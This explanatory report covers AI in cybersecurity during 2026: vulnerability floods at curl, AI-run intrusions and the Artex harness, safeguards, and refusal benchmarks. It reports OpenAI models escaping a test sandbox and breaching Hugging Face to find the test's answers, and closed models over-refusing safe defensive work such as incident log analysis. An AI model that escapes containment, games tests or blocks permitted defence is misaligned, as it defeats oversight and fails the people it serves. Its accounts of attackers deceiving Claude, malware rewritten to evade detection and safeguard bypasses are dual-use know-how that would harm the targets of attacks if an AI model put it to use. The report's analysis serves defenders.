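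Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team confirmed one, which was of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with very few false alarms.

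Other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of these fixed vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos was "primarily marketing", and that the model might be slightly better than the others but not by enough to matter much. He also said that all modern AI models are good at finding flaws, and that any project that hasn't used them probably has a huge number of undiscovered flaws.

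SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others took the result as a compliment to curl's code. Stenberg noted that the first tools had the most and easiest bugs to find. Even a strong model will look weak if it searches last, while almost any model will look good if it is the first to search a neglected program.

Epoch AI suggested in June that earlier AI tools had apparently found everything in curl that Mythos would otherwise have found. On 15 September, however, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw in curl that she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner service. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts on his blog that, under rare conditions, a malicious server could have used the flaw to run code on a computer that was sending the server a file. curl had published only two flaws of that severity since 2021.

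Either the May scan missed this flaw or the flaw entered the code later. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the scanner uses, so the discovery isn't enough to judge how good Mythos is. But it suggests that one disappointing scan is weak evidence that curl had few flaws left to find.

### The October releases

There seems to be no overall count yet of the vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026, but curl's records give figures for one project. Its developers brought a release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, because of the flaw Tong had found, and that release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. curl had published 188 in its entire history up to May. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) and earlier release notes put the total at 215 before the October release. The 22 new ones brought it to 237, an increase of about a quarter in five months.

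On 26 October, curl began requiring people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Only more serious flaws stay private until a fix is ready. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and write fixes. He concedes that attackers get slightly more time to use these flaws, but says the project had to do something to survive.

The curl project joined Anthropic's scanning programme at the end of October, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single message. The developers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

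### The work after discovery

Someone has to reproduce each reported flaw, decide how serious it is, find out which versions have it, write and test a fix, publish a release and warn users. With AI, finding a flaw now takes much less effort than these steps. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

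By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). The reports also came in bursts: *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) mentions 18 in 24 hours, as many as the project had received in two months two years earlier.

Most of these reports are good, which adds to maintainers' work. Early AI reports often described invented bugs, and a maintainer could dismiss them quickly. Stenberg says such reports have almost disappeared since the spring. The new ones describe real bugs in convincing detail, over hundreds of lines, so someone has to read them.

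Stenberg and his colleagues stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. They felt better within days and caught up on other work. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break. None of them seems to have minded it, and no worried company bought a support contract to get help. Several other projects took time off too. The break did not reduce the number of unreported flaws.

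curl isn't an isolated case. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, wrote in April that their procedures were "bursting at the seams". OpenAI makes a similar point about defenders in general. It says that they used to struggle to find vulnerabilities and are now overwhelmed by the number found, according to OpenAI.

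Several searchers also find the same flaw, and each sends a report. Garrity found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that projects had fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes one case in which AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report. Duplicate reports waste maintainers' time, but they show that different searchers tend to find the same flaws. An attacker with a good model might therefore find a flaw that is still waiting to be reported or fixed, so delay is riskier than it was when only a few experts could have found the flaw.

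A published fix then has to reach the machines that need it. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power infrastructure company that had found an old copy of curl's library in a Windows folder and wanted his help to update it. He couldn't, because another application had installed the file and only that application's maker could safely replace it. Thousands of Windows programs use the library, and a single computer may hold several copies of different ages.

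jyn, a programmer who writes about the spread of open-weight models, argues that installation is now the hard part. Critical systems may need someone to visit in person, or a slow rollout to avoid an interruption. A fixed Linux kernel does nothing for a power company that runs an old version of Windows.

### Why false alarms can matter more than the count

Once a team has more reports than it can handle, finding more flaws doesn't help it much. Suppose it takes *c* hours to check a report, a share *p* of the reports are right, and it takes *f* hours to fix a real flaw. The average time per fixed flaw is:

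hours per fix = *c*/*p* + *f*

When a tool sends more reports than a team with fixed hours can handle, the number of flaws the team fixes depends on the share of reports that are right, not on how many flaws the tool finds. For example, a team might have 100 hours a month and need two hours to check a report and six to fix a flaw. One tool sends 60 reports, of which 90% are right, and another sends 500, of which 20% are right. The first tool finds 54 real flaws and the second finds 100, but the team fixes about 12 a month with the first and six with the second.

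The second tool is the better choice only if a team has time to work through most of its reports or can easily check them automatically. A tool can also achieve a low false alarm rate by reporting only high-confidence findings, so a team that relies on such a tool may miss serious flaws.

A restricted model may help defenders most by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. Epoch AI thinks these are Mythos's main practical advantages in finding flaws. In AISLE's test, cheap models often reported a flaw in code that had already been repaired. If a stronger model saves each project a few hours per real flaw, it could be worth its price even when a cheap one finds the same flaws.

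The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Of the 45 reports curl received in November, 41 (91%) described real problems, but only five (11%) described vulnerabilities, all of them minor. At two hours per report, the team would spend 18 hours on checking for each vulnerability it confirmed. Stenberg found that these reports described bugs accurately but far too often classified them as vulnerabilities.

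By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical. The second figure matters more to maintainers who have time to fix only a few flaws.

Stenberg says that AI reports now often include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be difficult to produce and makes the report easier to check. Many also suggest a fix, though the curl team usually has to rewrite it. He asks people to begin each report with a few sentences in their own words about what is wrong and what harm it could do. He thinks anyone who can't do this doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it.

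## Reports and counts of real attacks

Unlike companies that search for flaws, attackers don't publish running totals of what they find, so the evidence about their use of AI comes from the developers whose models they misuse, from investigators, and from victims who have to report a breach.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The campaign had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

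Anthropic didn't name the model, but Claude Code was sold to the public and ran some of the best models of 2025. The group misled Claude about who they were and what the work was for. They also built a harness that connected Claude to ordinary penetration testing tools, most of them open-source, and ran many copies of Claude at once.

People chose the targets. Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, tried the passwords it found on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by its likely value. People approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a person spent two to ten minutes checking its work. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work overall.

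That estimate probably excludes the time spent building the harness. The operators also had to check Claude's output, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them but did not quantify the damage. The group appears to have passed its access to other teams, so some of the spying may have continued after the bans.

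### What banned users asked Claude to do

This campaign was unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four in five had used Claude Code. Most used Claude to prepare an attack, with 67% using it to develop malware and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network.

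Guru and colleagues scored each of the 832 accounts from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the attacker posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. They concede better detection may explain part of the rise. They picked accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, so the sample isn't random.

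The espionage group had a risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many techniques, but the group scored higher because its harness let Claude carry out one step after another. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of an account's score, so an attacker's skill is a poor guide to how much help they get from AI.

### Two groups from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

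One group's methods and targets fit those of Russian state espionage, and public reports link it to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. It got in mainly through phishing that abused the normal login process for cloud email. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used their networks to send malware to guests.

AI researched the targets, built the phishing sites, ran commands on victims' machines and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it. People directed the campaign and adjusted the agents' instructions.

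The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied email from at least eight, stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. The self-repairing malware is a problem for companies that rely on antivirus software, because each new detection used to slow attackers down. Anthropic says capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can write them.

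The second group consisted of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, criminals who steal data and threaten to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Most of that affiliate's confirmed breaches began with these or with keys stolen from GitHub users.

This attacker used an ordinary program for the scan. AI seems to have helped more once the criminals were inside unfamiliar systems. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. In another, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

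People still picked the victims and made the demands. One technology provider lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. A breach at a software provider exposed data from about 200 of its customers. The other attackers in Anthropic's report range from spies to amateurs. CyberScoop mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran what it calls an "exploit foundry".

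### Cheap models and ready-made harnesses

On 25 September 2026, a hacker started using AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, then left them to work on their own. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). The agents ran on DeepSeek models and Claude Code, and the tokens cost about $5,000.

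That is roughly $4 per target and $50 per breach, with a success rate of 8%. The simulated experts in the study by Murray and colleagues expected police attention and the cost of infrastructure to limit the number of attempts. Neither seems to have limited this attacker. The cost per breach is a poor measure of harm, though, because a breach can be anything from one stolen password to a copied customer database.

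In October, an AI agent attacked the coding platform OpenCode for at least 48 hours. Forlini reports that the attackers got into some accounts and spent up to $1,700 of each owner's money. The breach affected 1.4% of users. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, had fought off an AI agent in July.

Many of the attackers that autumn used Artex, a free harness for penetration testing that a Chinese security engineer had published that summer. The user describes a goal in words, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. Artex works with almost any model, including Claude, GPT, GLM and Kimi.

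*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attacker-controlled copies of Artex examined by the FBI mostly ran on Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. Attackers liked these models because they were capable and cheap, and showed no sign of refusing work described as penetration testing. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues also got their large uplift from a Flash model.

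Attackers used Artex against banks and other financial institutions in South Korea and Japan. Microsoft said that Chinese state-backed hackers also used it in an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Amazon found groups that used Artex to steal keys for AI services, then used the stolen keys to search for more. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's AI key to run attacks for about three weeks. In such cases, the victims pay for the AI used in the attack, and the attacker looks like a legitimate customer to the AI developer.

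The European Commission is the best-known victim. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission detected the first signs of the attack on 22 October. The attack disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. It found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified Artex, but neither the model nor the attackers' motive is public.

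The engineer removed Artex from GitHub in October, but other people had already copied it. Like model weights, a harness can't be recalled once published. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers.

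### The rise in autumn 2026

On 3 November, the head of the UK's NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

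The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the attackers weren't using the newly found vulnerabilities. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC attributed the rise to freely available harnesses combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. These let attackers work faster, search more thoroughly and learn from failures immediately. The attacks are noisy, so they are easy to detect, though later harnesses may be stealthier.

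Searching thoroughly helps attackers a lot, even when every weakness is old. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, two of which have a forgotten flaw. An attacker who checks 20 at random has about a 4% chance of finding at least one flawed system, while one who checks all 1,000 finds both.

The NCSC added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But many organisations don't follow good practice everywhere, and attackers now find the gaps sooner. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

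Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports 2,094 incidents between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The first 16 days of October accounted for 830 of the 2,094. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 in September, so the daily rate rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October.

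Some of that increase may come from attacks on shared suppliers, since one break-in at a cloud provider can affect many companies. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number is probably higher. *Double Trouble* says many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, but gives no number.

A second Japanese count has grown even faster. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches after Cyberattacks on Companies Soar in Japan* (2026) reports 666 million "cases" for January to November, 13.4 times the figure for all of 2025, with 460 million of them in October and November. The cases seem to be leaked records, because a single breach at the email delivery company Arara exposed 81 million addresses. If the total includes those addresses, they make up 12% of it.

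On 5 December, the FBI extended its warning about Artex to cover AI-run attacks in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) says that since at least October, attackers have used AI, which the US administration calls "super intelligence", against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. These attacks typically exploit several minor configuration mistakes together to gain control of a system. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI named no victims and gave no incident count, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

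### Gaps in the records

A developer can see misuse of the models it hosts but not what people do with downloaded models. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a hosted model and 200 use downloaded ones. The developer tightens its checks, and a year later 600 use the hosted model and 900 use downloaded ones. The developer sees 40% fewer attackers, although the total has risen by 25%.

Anthropic's finding about Fable and Mythos has the same limit. It is good evidence that criminals weren't gaining much from those two models by August, but it can't rule out attacks with other companies' frontier models. Spies who use a strong model quietly are also less likely to be reported than criminals who attack 1,200 websites.

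Victims see even less, because any records they have of the commands an attacker ran rarely identify the model that wrote them. The FBI says some attackers using Artex leave its name in their web requests, but the name identifies only the harness, not the model, and attackers can change it. Investigators learn more when they get hold of an attacker's server, as the FBI's findings about DeepSeek show.

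People may also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. In the week of the FBI's first Artex warning, Microsoft 365 went down and the US aviation authority halted flights nationwide for hours. Problems at several large banks followed. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting any of these outages to Artex, and several had ordinary technical causes.

Reporting habits change too. A company that reads about a wave of break-ins may check its own systems and discover one from months ago, which then counts as a new report. That could explain part of Japan's October figure but is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in two weeks, especially since the NCSC saw a rise in Britain over the same period.

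### The dispute over an open-weight Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, several people predicted severe harm if it spread. Lambert later collected some of their statements. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected it to give attackers zero-days for nearly all software and wrote, "It would be chaos." Anthropic said that such capabilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe.

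Lambert disagreed from the start in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his AI newsletter, Interconnects. He admitted that this case was more nuanced than earlier alarms about open models, because the risk was less hypothetical. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the question was already out of date. He read a warning from the Five Eyes, an alliance of intelligence agencies from English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep these capabilities from malicious users.

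In early autumn, Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He thought this would have sped up existing trends and led to more incidents, but not to a sudden jump. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release.

On October 30, after that month's wave of disclosures, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without exaggerating it. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

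In mid-September, Sanabria made his narrower prediction that criminals would keep exploiting old flaws until AI could do the whole job. The attack on 1,200 websites began nine days later.

| Who | What they expected | How it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert | More incidents after an open release, but no step change | Incidents have risen sharply, mostly through familiar weaknesses |
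| Wiblin | A disaster if criminals or hostile states got Mythos | Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, matches Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges; no known disaster from it so far |
| Mowshowitz | Zero-days for nearly all software, and chaos | Widespread disruption, but little evidence that zero-days caused it |
| Anthropic | Rapid spread, with possibly severe consequences | The capability spread within months; the consequences are serious but fall short of the worst fears |
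| Sanabria | Old flaws for now, then rapid adoption once AI could do the whole job | Both parts fit the autumn's attacks |

Lambert's prediction has been more accurate than Wiblin's so far, but the autumn's attacks are a poor test of either because the FBI found that attackers mostly ran Artex on DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The attacks show what a widely available model can do in a good harness, but they are little evidence of what criminals would do with a model as strong as Mythos.

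The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are also a poor guide to what would have happened after an open release in April. By August, Mozilla had fixed the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found, and Anthropic's partners had been searching their own software for months. An open release in April would have given attackers the model before any of that work was done. Defenders would have had it too, and Lambert thinks open models help balance attack and defence. But attackers would probably have gained more at first, because defenders were soon finding flaws faster than they could fix them.

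The two sides also never agreed on what would count as a step change. A fivefold rise in Japan's daily breach reports could count as one, even if every attack used an old method. The NCSC now applies the phrase to the models themselves in its December post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

There is still little evidence that AI-powered attacks are taking down public infrastructure. The news site The Record reported in early December that the American Bar Association blamed such attacks for keeping its website down for ten days. It also reported that a suspected ransomware attack had forced a Paris clinic to cancel nearly 150 operations, though it isn't clear whether AI played any part.

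A better test began in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attacks using the model may appear soon, since criminals began misusing Artex within weeks of its release. Artex already works with Kimi models, and K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any hacking tasks in AISI's tests.

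## Refusals and restricted access

AISI turned off Claude Mythos 5's safeguards for testing but didn't need to do this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused no requests. Two equally capable models can therefore affect security very differently, depending on who is allowed to use them and which requests they answer.

### Sorting requests and users

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four classes. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a power plant. It also blocks high-risk work, such as developing exploits or moving through a network. Penetration testers do this every day, but only their identity and authorisation distinguish a test from a crime, and Anthropic wants better ways to check both before allowing this work. It allows some lower-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already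 find. It doesn't intend to block ordinary defence, such as fixing known flaws, analysing logs and responding to incidents.

Anthropic tries to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. This rule applies the idea of marginal risk to individual requests, and it should allow Fable to find more vulnerabilities as those other models improve.

Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, do much of the blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also trains the model itself to refuse, and searches past use for signs of misuse.

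Anthropic expects people to keep finding ways around these safeguards. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of broadly effective bypasses in other developers' models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks described Fable's safeguards to SC Media as "speed bumps rather than barricades". He thinks they slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop those with enough time and money.

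Filters can't verify a user's identity, so developers also vet users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives a small group of partners access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's wider programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives users who pass stricter identity checks more capable models with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI continued to block vetted users from using GPT-5.5 for password theft, malware deployment or attacks on other people's systems. It also required a phishing-resistant login for its most permissive models, because a criminal who stole an account would get the same access. In some areas, a developer may not trust vetting at all. Martin reports that on 8 December, Anthropic said it would block every customer from using Claude to work on breaking encryption.

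### What survives when the weights are public

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. The table shows what happens to each one when the developer publishes the weights.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | As good as the identity checks | Gone |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer can tighten them at any time | Gone, unless a hosting company adds its own |
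| Monitoring and bans | The developer can spot misuse and close accounts | Gone for private copies |
| Trained refusals | Work alongside the filters | Remain until somebody removes them |
| Leaving attack material out of training | Limits what the model learns | Lasts longest, but users can supply some of the missing material |

Trained refusals are fragile because only one team has to remove them. Tse and colleagues point out that this team can then publish the altered model for people who couldn't have changed it themselves.

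Some researchers consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can give the model the missing information through a search tool, and researchers don't yet know which texts produce which abilities. Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biological weapons, because hacking relies heavily on programming skills that developers want their models to have.

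Some open-weight models refuse few offensive cyber requests, even without modification. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's safeguards allowed help with exploit development. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it on its cyber benchmark.

### CyberDualEval

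A good safeguard would stop attackers without getting in defenders' way. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested how close ten models come to this. They gave the models three separate requests about each of 430 pieces of software with known flaws: find and explain a flaw, demonstrate it with a minimal example, and build an exploit.

All the explanations counted as safe and all the exploits as risky. The demonstrations were harder to classify, because some only crash a program while others are practically a finished attack. Three security experts scored each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that would leave an attacker less work to do. The 157 that scored 1 or 2 counted as safe, and the 273 that scored 3 or 4 as risky. That made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

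Any two experts gave the same score only about half the time, though they agreed 82% of the time on whether a demonstration was safe or risky. Saebo and colleagues tested whether the scores were meaningful in practice by giving two models finished demonstrations and asking for exploits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built 26 of 27 exploits with demonstrations that scored 4, compared with 15 without them.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28 to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, almost never refused. On the 401 requests whose results the team could check automatically, they succeeded at 62 to 68% of the safe ones and 59 to 64% of the risky ones, the highest rates of any models tested.

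GPT-6 Astra had the lowest refusal rate on safe requests, 28%, almost entirely because it refused every demonstration, safe or not. It refused only five of the 430 requests to explain a flaw. A developer might reasonably accept that trade-off. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, 62%, which implies that it refused about half of the requests to explain a flaw. Saebo and colleagues counted a request as refused if Anthropic passed it to the weaker Opus 5, so ordinary users may have received answers to some of these requests from Opus 5.

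The other two closed models answered some risky requests and were poor at distinguishing risky requests from safe ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safer demonstrations but only 76% of the more dangerous ones.

Refusals counted as failures, which explains much of the open-weight models' lead. When Opus 5.5 answered a safe request, it succeeded 78% of the time. Defenders may therefore still be better off with a closed model if it answers their requests.

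The developers' filters produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. That is encouraging for vetted defenders, because a developer can relax a filter for one customer without retraining the model. But a filter often stopped the work before the model had done anything, so the figure doesn't show that the unfiltered models would have helped attackers.

Saebo and colleagues also tried adding a plausible reason for the request, such as a course assignment or work on a security team. This made little difference to three of the five models tested. Of the other two, one refused fewer risky requests, and Opus 5.5 refused more safe ones. An honest defender who explains the situation may therefore get less help than one who gives no reason, and a filter cannot check whether the explanation is true.

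The study ran each model only once, with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, so it can't show how well access for vetted users works. But even the lowest refusal rate could be harmful if most people who ask about security are honest. If 1% of requests come from attackers, a filter that blocks all of those and 28% of the rest would block about 28 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

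### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face had this problem during a real attack from 9 to 13 July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI agent got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and reached several groups of internal machines. The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company's security team had to analyze.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with frontier models hosted by their developers. The log was full of real attack commands, so the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

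Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that refused much of the work, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the uses it doesn't intend to block. By that standard, these refusals were false alarms, a consequence of a large safety margin.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, in which they were set to refuse fewer requests. The models had escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, although Hugging Face had needed the access more two weeks earlier.

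In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, as saying that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its disclosure was more moderate than either man's comments. In it, the company said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack.

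GLM-5.2 helped the team understand the attack, but the team ended it in the usual way, by fixing the flaw, replacing the stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. Hugging Face had the hardware and engineers to change models during an emergency, which most hospitals lack.

### The US order of June 2026

Governments can restrict access too. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

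The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

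Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic then restored Fable worldwide. Some US organisations already had government approval to use Mythos 5 again, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but that also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

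Nationality is a poor guide to intent. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a European programmer couldn't have used it even to check her own code.

### Limits on open-weight releases

Open-weight developers have fewer options, most of which they must use before release. Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. In August, it delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during the delay.

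Two weeks is a short head start. Firefox users typically waited longer than that for a fix Mozilla had already written. Z.ai's partners could have dealt with some urgent flaws in that time, but they probably couldn't have both searched much software and got the fixes installed.

The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled its failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

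Although this material was left out of its training, the model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. No one outside Moonshot seems to have tested a version trained with the material, so it is hard to say how much removing it hinders a real attack.

### The cases for and against restriction

Restricting access to frontier models gives some defenders time to find flaws before similar models become widely available. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four to seven months, and Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws in less than two months. Even a few months are valuable if, as Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues, attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't change its defenses that quickly.

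On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company also delayed its next model by six weeks and may extend the delay in January. These steps do not slow down developers of open-weight models.

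The case against restricting access is that the extra time it provides goes to the wrong people. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford it, while the independent maintainers whose software they rely on have to deal with the flaws that others find. Developers have tried to correct this. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits, and Z.ai lets open-source maintainers scan their code with a GLM model for free, though maintainers still need time to fix the flaws it finds.

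Lack of access to the best model for finding flaws may not do much harm to a project like curl, which already gets more reports than it can handle. A refusal during an attack is worse, because defenders don't have time to apply for vetting while an intruder is copying files.

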